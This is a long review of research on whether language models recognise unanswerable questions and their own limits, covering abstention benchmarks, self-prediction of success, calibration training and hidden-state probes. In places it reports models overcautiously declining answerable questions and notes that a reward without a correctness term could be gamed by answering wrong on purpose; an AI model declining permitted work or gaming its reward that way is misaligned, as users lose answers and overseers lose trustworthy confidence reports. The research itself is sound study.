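*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable. But an agent that abstains also has to decide what to do next, which depends on why it abstained. Suppose an owner asks how much medicine to give a dog. If the question leaves out the dog's weight, the agent has to ask the owner, because a web search won't find it. If the model can't recall the maximum safe dose, the agent should look it up, because the owner probably doesn't know it either.

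Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether 18 models can tell unanswerable questions from questions beyond their own ability. Their benchmark, UA-Bench, has over 3,500 questions from six datasets. The unanswerable ones come from SelfAware and from maths problems with a condition removed. The answerable ones are olympiad maths problems and research questions that usually require a web search, which the models couldn't do. For each question, a model had to give an answer, report that the question was unanswerable, or report that the answer was beyond its ability.

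Ren and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each kind of report. The question-fault score is high if a model flags the unanswerable questions but not the answerable ones it failed, and the own-limit score is high if it does the reverse. The table gives six of the 18 results, in percent.

| Model | Knowledge: right answers | Knowledge: question-fault | Knowledge: own-limit | Maths: right answers | Maths: question-fault | Maths: own-limit |
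|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 78 | 67 | 38 | 82 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 74 | 67 | 63 | 83 | 87 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 72 | 29 | 90 | 58 | 71 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 70 | 49 | 77 | 60 | 90 |
| Qwen3-235B, instruction-tuned | 18 | 73 | 53 | 79 | 70 | 85 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 14 | 68 | 41 | 80 | 68 | 0 |

Most models were better at spotting a faulty question than at recognising their own limits. On the knowledge questions, the 18 models scored between 45 and 78 for spotting faulty questions and between 4 and 67 for recognising their own limits. Gemini 3 Flash gave the most correct answers in both subjects but had one of the weaker scores for recognising its own limits on the knowledge questions.

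The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had an own-limit score of zero in maths, meaning that it attributed none of its failures there to its own ability. Ren and colleagues tested five Qwen3 models with and without reasoning, and the own-limit score in maths was lower with reasoning in all five. On the knowledge questions, it rose in three and fell in two. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on solvable problems leads a model to treat problems as solvable, so when it can't find a solution, it attributes the failure to the question. Some models did this with factual questions too. Asked which joke somebody had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008, they described the question as vague, although it was clear. An agent that made this mistake would ask the user to clarify when it should search the page's edit history.

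The own-limit score can reward overcaution. If a model declines a question that it could have solved, the question counts as a failure and the model gets credit for recognising its limit. Only the share of right answers reveals this overcaution. GPT-5 mini answered 2 percent of the knowledge questions correctly, which suggests that it declined many of them, so its score of 49 for recognising its own limits may be too high.

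Ren and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models on 5,000 maths problems, some rewritten to be too hard or to lack a condition. They rewarded the models for correct reports as well as right answers. Own-limit scores in maths rose from 23 to 54 for one model and from 19 to 61 for the other, with no loss of accuracy. Scores on the knowledge questions also rose, although the training contained only maths.

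### Questions that the material partly covers

Companies often give a chatbot documents to answer from, and those documents may cover only part of what a customer asks. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a small pilot on this situation, run in November 2026. In one scenario, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether a 70 percent average is enough. The model might receive material on the first two points and nothing on the third.

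The test used five scenarios, each with six versions of the material, and two models answered each of the 30 cases five times. Another run of one of the models, claude-haiku-4-5, judged each part of each answer separately. The basic prompt called the model an advisory assistant and introduced the text as its reference material. In the second condition, Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from that material and to point out anything the material didn't cover.

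| | claude-haiku-4-5, basic prompt | claude-haiku-4-5, with instruction | llama3.1:8b, basic prompt | llama3.1:8b, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported claim added | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

The drop from 71 percent to zero shows that claude-haiku-4-5 could detect which parts the material covered. By default it didn't act on this, perhaps because the basic prompt contained no instruction to do so. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, and a user might welcome a correct answer from the model's own knowledge. The high default rates therefore reflect how the models interpret the task more than what they can detect. But adding the instruction also made llama3.1:8b withhold some answers that were in the material.

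With the instruction, most of the remaining errors overstated how definite the material was. For instance, the material stated that many job sites prohibit bots, and a model answered the question about them with "no". These errors are hard to score. When Mohammadi replaced the judge with a stronger model, claude-sonnet-5-5, the share of covered parts with an added claim rose from 2 to 17 percent for claude-haiku-4-5 and from 8 to 19 percent for llama3.1:8b. The change of judge hardly affected the figures for uncovered parts under the instruction, which were 2 and 9 percent, so the main result doesn't depend on the judge.

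The result depends on 30 cases in three subject areas and on two fairly small models. Mohammadi wrote the cases and the scoring rules and did all the hand-labelling. The result is good evidence that a short instruction can have a very large effect, but a rate of zero on five scenarios doesn't mean that claude-haiku-4-5 would never fill a gap in longer or messier documents.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

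An instruction doesn't always work so well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five open-weight reasoning models maths problems that had lost a condition or become inconsistent, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models abstained on only 17 to 54 percent of these problems. Sometimes a model invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge in a shopping problem. In other cases it repeated the same reasoning until it reached the 10,000-token limit. The pilot's task of comparing three short questions with a page of text is probably easier than finding the flaw in a competition problem, which may explain much of the difference in results.

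Liu and colleagues argue that the models detect the flaw but fail to act on it. When they interrupted a model that was repeating itself and asked for its answer, it correctly abstained in more than half of the cases. When they instead asked the models at these points to explain why the problem was unanswerable, many explanations were correct, but this is weaker evidence because the request itself reveals that the problem has no answer. A probe trained on the hidden states separated answerable from unanswerable problems with an accuracy that mostly exceeded 80 percent by the end of the reasoning. Liu and colleagues then used a signal of this kind to steer the models towards abstaining, which raised abstention to between 61 and 78 percent and lowered accuracy on the answerable problems by at most 2.5 percentage points.

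*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) measured the same failure directly by examining the chains of thought. Qwen3-4B identified the gap in nearly four out of five unanswerable questions, but still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7 percent of those cases. By these figures, well over half of its failures came after it had identified the gap.

They then trained the model on a single question about the price of a 36-minute payphone call, which omitted the initial rate. The training adjusted the model's ordinary responses to match those it gave when prompted to abstain from unanswerable questions. The table shows the effect on 744 test questions in maths, history and science.

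| Qwen3-4B | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt or training | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Prompt to abstain | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on one question | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

After training, the model overrode its own diagnosis in only 4.5 percent of cases. A probe fitted to the original model worked about as well on the trained one (average AUROC 0.957 before and 0.955 after), so the training seems to have changed how the model responded to a gap, not how well it detected one. Training on the same payphone question with the rate restored had no such effect.

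Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a prompt increased abstention, but they doubted that it could fix what they saw as models' inability to reason about uncertainty. Li and Gu's results suggest that at least small Qwen3 models mostly have this ability when a question lacks information, but don't use it by default. This may not hold when the model lacks the facts needed to answer. Li and Gu report that longer training made the models decline more hard science questions that do have answers, where a gap in the model's knowledge can be mistaken for missing information in the question.

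It is also unclear how general the internal signal is. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on six open-weight models. The probes transferred well between sets with the same kind of gap, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97 between two maths sets and 0.77 to 0.90 between two sets of questions about a passage. Probes trained on SelfAware were close to chance on one of the maths sets, but the researchers couldn't establish whether the models represent the two kinds of gap separately. Using a probe to decide when four of the models should abstain increased the share of questions on which they behaved correctly from 32 to 43 percent to 52 to 61 percent, but a one-line prompt did better, at 58 to 66 percent.

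### Asking for what is missing

If the user has the missing information, the useful response is to ask for it, and one question often isn't enough. Suppose a model has to identify a swimming animal that could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. To be sure of telling them apart, it needs to know whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. Huang and colleagues, most of them at Harvard, built 5,251 problems of this kind in maths, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. The general-knowledge problems are games of twenty questions. For all the others, the researchers know exactly how many details are missing.

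In the logic problems, the models almost always recognised that something was missing. Asked how many details they needed, they answered "none" for only 0.6 percent of the incomplete problems, though a model that always reported a gap would do at least as well on this measure. They were much worse at judging how much was missing. With two details missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. When asked to pick the details they needed, no model chose exactly the right set in more than 40 percent of the problems with two missing, or 20 percent of those with three. Telling the models how many details were missing helped only a little.

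The models then asked questions one at a time and often stopped too early. A poor first question did little harm if the second was useful. For 12 of 14 models, the chance of eventually getting enough information was then within 5 percentage points of the chance after a good first question. When Huang and colleagues supplied all the missing details in the logic problems, the models answered correctly, so the failures came from not asking for enough. In this test, the models faced no penalty for asking questions and always got a reply, so they had less reason to stop early than they would with a busy user.

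Kamiński and colleagues tried to correct the timing. They built 423 conversations in which a simulated user reveals the details of a task one by one, and used a probe to decide when the model should ask a question instead of answering. Probes trained on single questions failed, typically indicating that the information was complete one or two turns too soon. Probes trained on conversations worked better, but no better than a classifier that used only the user's words. Even perfect timing didn't always help. Qwen3.5-9B completed 72 percent of the tasks when it asked a question exactly when information was missing, and 76 percent when it simply replied to each message. Answering too early did little harm in these conversations because the model could revise its answer when the remaining details arrived, but an agent may be unable to undo an action such as deleting a file or placing an order.

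## Experiments in which a model predicts its own success

Predicting its own success on a complete question demands more of a model than detecting missing information, because one model may answer the question correctly and another may not. To test this ability, researchers compare a model's prediction, or a choice that depends on one, with the model's actual performance.

### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) defined two measures that researchers still use, in experiments on Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. P(True) is a model's confidence in an answer it has already proposed. The model answers a question such as "Who was the first president of the United States?" and then sees the question again, with its answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability it assigns to "(A)". For P(IK),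 short for "probability that I know", the model predicts its chance of answering correctly before it proposes any answer, which is closer to detecting a gap in advance.

The largest model's answers were far more likely to be right when P(True) was above 50 percent. But P(True) was well calibrated only when the prompt included examples of the task, and without them it usually stayed close to 50 percent. Showing the model several of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly when the answers were short.

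P(IK) required training. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and trained the model to predict the share that were right. They then tested it on other kinds of task. The table shows the AUROC for the largest model.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
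| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

When the predictor was trained only on trivia, its discrimination carried over to arithmetic but was much weaker on the other three tasks. Its calibration was often poor on the new tasks. On the passages, for example, P(IK) was low almost everywhere, whether or not the model could supply the missing word. A developer who trained such a predictor on trivia and used it on code would have a weak signal and no reliable cut-off.

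P(IK) rose when the prompt contained relevant information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model had a P(IK) of 18 percent. This rose to 78 percent when the prompt also contained a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, even though the P(IK) training had included no such articles.

A model could produce good P(IK) scores just by recognising which questions are hard for everyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different training text, using only the trivia questions that one answered correctly and the other didn't. Model A's average P(IK) was 46 percent on the questions only it got right and 41 percent on those only B got right. Model B's average was 48 percent on the questions only it got right and 41 percent on those only A got right. So P(IK) contained only a little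 information about what the particular model knew.

### The Delegate Game

A confidence rating may reflect what people usually write about hard questions, not anything about the model. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), the models never have to state one. The design borrows from experiments on animals, in which an animal can skip a trial if it is unsure. The Delegate Game has four steps:

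1. The model takes a baseline test of 447 science questions from a benchmark called GPQA or 500 factual questions from SimpleQA. Each set has a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.
2. The model sees a record of 50 other questions, which shows how often a teammate answered correctly.
3. For each question in the game, the model either answers or delegates to the teammate. The goal is to get as many right answers as possible for the team.
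4. Ackerman compares these choices with the baseline results. A model that can judge its own chances should delegate more of the questions it got wrong.

A model might also delegate questions that merely look difficult. Ackerman therefore controlled statistically for subject, human-rated difficulty, answer type, question length and the share of non-letter characters. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right. The result is a partial correlation between baseline correctness and the decision to answer. It is 0 if the two are unrelated after these controls and 1 if they match perfectly.

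Many of the 17 models had correlations significantly above zero, and newer models tended to do better. But the highest correlation was only about 0.3, which accounts for roughly 9 percent of the variation that the surface features left unexplained. Few models showed the effect on all four question sets. Ackerman also replaced baseline correctness with how evenly the model had spread its probability over the answer options, and the best model's correlation rose to nearly 0.5. This is a fairer test of whether a model uses the signal in its token probabilities, because that signal separated right from wrong baseline answers imperfectly, with AUROCs of only 0.5 to 0.75.

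Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score by delegating above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. Most teams did substantially worse than their better player. Some models, especially GPT-5, were reluctant to delegate. Others relied on misleading cues. For example, several delegated more of the factual questions with numeric answers, although they had done better than average on those in the baseline test. Nearly 30 percent of the cues that predicted delegation were misleading in this way.

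Ackerman cautions that the controls may have missed some surface features, and that training may have taught some models which kinds of question they are bad at. The effect might also be mechanical, because the model could answer straight away and a strong candidate answer might have outcompeted the option to delegate. In a version where the model first gave only its decision, the effect was smaller but mostly remained.

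A companion task, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman showed the model a question from the baseline test, told it that its earlier answer was wrong without revealing that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid it. Because any change of wording can alter an answer, Ackerman compared the results with a neutral version, in which the model was told that its earlier answer had been lost. A model that changes 20 percent of its answers in the neutral version and 60 percent in the game has gained 40 of a possible 80 percentage points, so it scores 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5.

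A model could also change its answers by choosing at random, picking implausible options or behaving more erratically. Ackerman could rule out all three explanations on both multiple-choice sets only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. According to *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same experiments, GPT-4o switched to its original second choice on 73 percent of the factual questions where it changed its answer, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. But all the models were most likely to change the answers they had been least sure of, which should have been the hardest to avoid if the models were anticipating their answers as a person might.

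### Predicting success on coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three programming experiments on an agent's decision to start a job it may fail at, a decision that has little in common with answering trivia questions.

Barkan and colleagues first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks without attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but more capable models were not generally better at this. Only the Claude models showed a trend towards less overconfidence and better predictions of which tasks they would solve. The researchers had to switch off the models' reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the task in its hidden chain of thought before predicting.

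In the second experiment, failure cost money. A model received nine offers of work in a row, each for one Python task. It could decline, or accept and then earn $1 for a correct solution or lose $1 for a wrong one. Earlier offers and results stayed in the prompt. Half of the tasks were solvable for the model, so its average profit per offer was

(a − b) / 2

where a is the share of solvable tasks it accepted and b the share of unsolvable ones. Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and neither does accepting at random. Perfect selection earns 50 cents per offer.

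GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident, kept accepting and made a profit of about zero. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had become more cautious but no better at distinguishing the tasks it could do from those it couldn't. Caution raised its profit because its estimates already contained some information, which it had wasted by accepting too many tasks. GPT-4.5 and the other Sonnet models also gained mainly by accepting fewer tasks. No model fully corrected its overconfidence, although the prompt stated that accepting a task and failing was a sign of it. The models' decisions were close to rational given the probabilities they stated, so the main problem was the estimates.

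This experiment provides little evidence about self-knowledge in the strict sense, because Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks from those that either all their original models had solved or all had failed. A model could therefore select well by judging how hard a task was for models in general.

The third experiment gave agents 499 software repair tasks, each with a limit of 70 tool calls. After every call, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. When the agents reviewed their finished work, four of the ten models were significantly better at telling the tasks they had solved from those they had failed than they had been after their first tool call. In the Sonnet models, this ability improved early and then fell below where it had started, because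 they quickly became confident about the tasks they would solve, while their confidence about the others rose more slowly to a similar level. Reasoning models did no better than the rest.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in newer models on 100 harder repairs. A second agent, built on the same model as the one doing the repair, inspected the code and estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished repair.

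| Model | Repairs that succeeded | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards | AUROC afterwards, told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

For all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made after it. With only 100 tasks, each difference could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair makes the reviewing agent more confident. In one case, an agent estimated a 45 percent chance of success before starting because the repair depended on the exact name of a browser setting, which it couldn't look up. The reviewing agent saw a tidy repair and estimated 82 percent, but the repair failed.

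Here confidence fell during the work, whereas it had risen in the Sonnet models. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success dropped from 58 percent a quarter of the way through a task to 17 percent three quarters of the way through. But it dropped slightly more on the tasks that succeeded than on those that failed, so an operator who stopped the agent when its confidence fell would have stopped runs that were going to succeed.

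Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made all three models less overconfident. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad repairs by almost the same amount, about 11 or 12 points, so it became more cautious but no better at telling them apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad repairs than for good ones, but the sample is again too small to be sure.

### Can an outsider predict just as well?

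A model can beat chance in all of these tests without any privileged access to its own state. A harder test is whether it can predict its own success better than another model can predict it.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran this comparison on 21 open-weight models. They used pairs of sentences, only one of which was grammatical. For each pair, they calculated how much more probability a model gave one sentence than the other, and they also asked the model which sentence was better. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match another model's probabilities.

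Song and colleagues controlled for how similar each pair of models was, and some pairs were copies of one model trained from different random starting points. Without this control, the test would be misleading, because a model's replies should match a similar model's probabilities better than a very different one's, and every model is most similar to itself. With the control, models had no advantage in predicting themselves. Even within a single model, the correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. In a second experiment, models judged which of two words better continued a text. The result was the same, including on random strings of words where no continuation was correct.

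The finding is about linguistic judgments and may not extend to missing facts. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger proprietary models might do better. The copies were so alike that a small advantage over them would have been hard to detect.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict success on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 percent. These scores are limited evidence because Llama gets about 78 percent of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate as either model. When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers.

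They then trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, as an outside predictor on the records of eight models at once. The table compares its AUROC with that of Qwen3-8B trained only on the target's record. Both predictors were given the question and the target's answer.

| Model whose success is predicted | Trained on that model's record | Trained on eight models' records |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
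| Gemma 3 27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3-8B (the predictor itself) | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Phi-3-mini (not among the eight) | 0.853 | 0.876 |

The general predictor was better in every comparison, even against Qwen3-8B trained to predict itself. For Llama 3 70B, it scored 0.849, against 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). The general predictor had seen about eight times as many examples as each specialised predictor, which may explain part of its lead. It was also given the answers, so it was partly judging finished work, which doesn't help an agent that must decide before acting. When the predictors were given only the question, the general one was still about 2 percentage points more accurate.

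Like P(IK), the general predictor was poorly calibrated on new material. After training on MMLU, it ranked trivia answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia, with AUROCs of 0.896 and 0.895. But its average calibration error was 10.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the trivia-trained predictor. Recalibrating it on 5 percent of the trivia data reduced the error to 3.1 points.

These results don't rule out the small advantage that Kadavath and colleagues found. They looked only at questions on which their two models differed, whereas Xiao and colleagues averaged over a whole test. Most questions are easy for both models or hard for both, so a small advantage on the rest would barely change the average. For most questions, a developer can rely on an outside predictor trained on past results. Even where a model differs from its peers, the measured benefit of self-prediction is small.

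### Does training help?

Training can make a model abstain more often without making it better at choosing when to abstain. Cheng and colleagues' *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) was an early attempt to teach this choice. They sorted questions by whether a particular assistant could answer them, then trained it to reply "I don't know" to the ones it couldn't. The assistant learned to decline most of those questions, but when it was trained only to imitate the desired replies, it also declined questions it could have answered. One would expect this if training had partly just raised the confidence the assistant needed before answering.

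Reinforcement learning can reward accurate confidence directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues gave a model a point for a right answer and subtracted the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

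The expected reward is highest, at p², when the model's stated confidence q equals its true chance of being right, p. The model therefore does best by stating its confidence accurately, and it still gains by being right more often. Without the point for a right answer, it could get the maximum reward by answering wrongly on purpose and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues reported better calibration without a loss of accuracy, including on datasets outside the training. But lowering every estimate also improves an overconfident model's calibration, as the bug-hunting prompt did for GPT-5.2-Codex, so this result doesn't show that the model learned to spot its failures. Developers use related rewards to teach search agents when to look something up.

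In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) tried to improve discrimination and measured it separately from caution. They gave a model each trivia question in two separate conversations, asking for the answer in one and asking whether it knew the answer, yes or no, in the other. The reward was 2 points for "yes" with a right answer, 0 for "yes" with a wrong answer, and 1 for "no" with either. Here too, a model can't gain by deliberately answering wrong.

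Because the reward depends on two separate conversations, Park and colleagues used an evolution strategy instead of the usual gradient-based training. They made many copies of the model, added small random changes to each copy's weights, and scored each copy. They then moved the original model's weights towards the changes that had scored well, and repeated the process.

Their main measure is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

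The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model replied "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrongly answered questions for which it did. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The measure d′ is z of the hit rate minus z of the false-alarm rate, so it is zero for a model that replies "yes" equally often in both cases, no matter how often that is. Gemini 3 Flash's yes-or-no replies matched its results on 91 percent of the questions, a higher share than for GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it got 93 percent of the questions right and replied "yes" to 96 percent, so most of its replies would have matched even if they were unrelated to its results. Its d′ was 0.68, compared with 0.94 and 0.95 for the other two.

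Training raised d′ in all five small open-weight models, from a range of 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02. In Qwen2.5-3B, it rose from 0.29 to 1.02. The published figures imply that before training, this model replied "yes" for 23 percent of the questions it got right and 15 percent of those it got wrong. After training, the figures were 71 and 31 percent. Training made "yes" more frequent in four of the five models, so its effect was not just to make them reply "yes" less often. AUROC rose to about 0.75 in the three Qwen models for which Park and colleagues plotted it. This is a large improvement, but untrained signals often reach the same level on factual questions.

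Some of the gain carried over to a different format. Park and colleagues gave the Qwen models a single prompt that allowed them to answer "I don't know", a reply they had never used in training. The share of questions that Qwen2.5-3B either answered correctly or declined when it would otherwise have been wrong rose from 60 to 78 percent. The other two models gained 12 and 7 points. Park and colleagues also report improvements on other datasets and in other languages.

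In their strictest test, they taught Qwen2.5-1.5B answers about invented events, which no model could have seen before, and then ran the self-assessment training on ordinary trivia. On the invented events, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They interpret this as evidence that the model consults its own internal states. The other figures suggest a less favourable reading. The model answered 51 percent of these questions correctly, but its yes-or-no predictions of success were right for only 49 percent, down from 54 percent before the self-assessment training. With a positive d′, those numbers are possible only if the model replied "no" to almost every question. The higher d′ therefore rests on very few "yes" replies, and an agent that followed these predictions would have looked up or escalated nearly everything, including most of the questions it could answer.

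## Probes that predict errors from hidden states

A probe can predict whether a model's answer will be right before the model writes its first word, without relying on the model's self-reports. This adds almost no computation, so an agent could check every question this way and look up the answer when the score is low. But the hidden state also encodes the question in detail, so a probe, like P(IK), might mostly detect which questions are hard for any model.

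### How to build a probe

The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model a large set of questions with known answers. For each question, save the hidden state at the last token, before the model generates anything. Each layer gives one vector. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers, each vector has 2,048 numbers.
2. Let the model answer, and label each saved hidden state by whether the answer was right or wrong.
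3. Fit a classifier to part of the data, usually a logistic regression.
4. Test it on questions that it has not seen. A common method is to split the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth and rotate.

A logistic regression calculates

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of the products. Fitting means choosing w and the constant b so that the observed labels become as probable as possible. Step 4 matters because a classifier with thousands of weights can match a few hundred labels by coincidence.

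A simpler kind of probe needs no fitting. It takes the average hidden state before right answers and the average before wrong ones, and draws a line from the second to the first. With w now standing for the difference between the two averages and m for the point halfway between them, the score is

score(h) = (h − m)·w / |w|

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and averaged (4, 3) before right answers and (1, −1) before wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length |w| is 5, and m is (2.5, 1). A new question with the hidden state (3.5, 2) scores ((3.5 − 2.5) × 3 + (2 − 1) × 4) / 5 = 1.4. The score is positive, so the new state lies closer to the average for right answers. The score isn't a probability, and a developer must choose a cut-off before acting on it.

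Both kinds of probe require access to the model's internals, so researchers test them on open-weight models, mostly small ones. A company that pays to use a proprietary model usually can't build a probe for it.

### "No Answer Needed"

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used the difference of averages on six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained the probe on about 48,500 questions from TriviaQA and applied it without retraining to five other question sets. Those sets included questions about which country Hungerford is in, when Thabo Mbeki was born and which country won the men's team gymnastics at the 1948 Olympics.

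They compared the probe with two alternatives. One was the confidence, from 0 to 100 percent, that the model stated when asked. The other was a question-only predictor, a logistic regression trained on the same trivia results. Its input was an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model produced to represent the question's text. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

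| Test questions | Probe | Question-only predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

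On trivia, the question-only predictor beat the probe for five of the six models, so these results alone give little reason to think that hidden states contain more than the question does. On new kinds of question, the probe beat the question-only predictor for all six models on birth years, cities and arithmetic, and for five on medals. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the question-only predictor learned features specific to trivia, while the probe found a more general signal of competence. Excluding school maths problems, the probe also beat stated confidence in every case except Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic, where stated confidence scored 0.913 and the probe 0.835.

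On school maths problems, the probe did little better than chance. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar pattern with P(IK), which carried over from trivia to arithmetic much better than to word problems. The six models tested with the probe solved only 11 to 44 percent of the school maths problems, which is low for models of their size. They may have had little room to write out their working, so the probe's result may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

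Training the probe on about 160 trivia questions gave robust results, and 2,560 were as good as the full set. The choice of questions matters more than the number. Probes trained on one of the narrower sets, such as cities, only sometimes worked on the others. Their directions were mostly close to perpendicular, which suggests that they had partly learned cues specific to one kind of question. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found the same limit in probes that judge an answer after the model has written it. These generalised to tasks that need a similar skill, but not to all tasks.

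Some of the models replied "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt pressed them for an answer. Those questions had lower probe scores than even the questions the models answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction also measures confidence. However, they had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when training the probe, so it may partly have learned to predict that a model is about to decline to answer.

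The highest and lowest scores for Mistral 7B suggest another interpretation, that the score simply rises with a person's fame. Among the model's correct answers about birth years, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, and those for a British actor and an American film-maker scored lowest. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, whose birth year the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882.

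### Is the signal already in the question?

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, argues that many published probes may owe their accuracy to the text of the question. Datasets commonly mix easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ended, so a classifier can predict errors from the year in the question. To break the link between year and error, Kazei built ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 cover well-known older facts, 488 cover recent facts, and 153 cover older facts that are obscure but probably appeared in the training data, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars.

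Kazei then measured how far a logistic-regression probe beat the best of four predictors that had no access to the hidden states. The simplest used word frequencies. The second used features such as the length of the question, the third added its subject, and the fourth also added whether Kazei had classed it as well known, obscure or recent. The fourth is a demanding comparison because a deployed system wouldn't normally have a person's judgment of how hard each question is.

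On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best question-only predictor at predicting whether answers were right. It was 3.0 points more accurate on the older questions and 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure ones. All three differences are within the variation between test splits. Even a margin of a point or two would mean little, because Kazei reports the probe's best result from 29 sets of hidden states, which slightly inflates its accuracy.

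The results on Llama 3.2 3B were very different. Kazei repeated the comparison on samples from TriviaQA and PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. Each sample had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would be correct half the time. The table shows the probe's average margin over the best question-only predictor, in percentage points.

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
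|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 | not tested |
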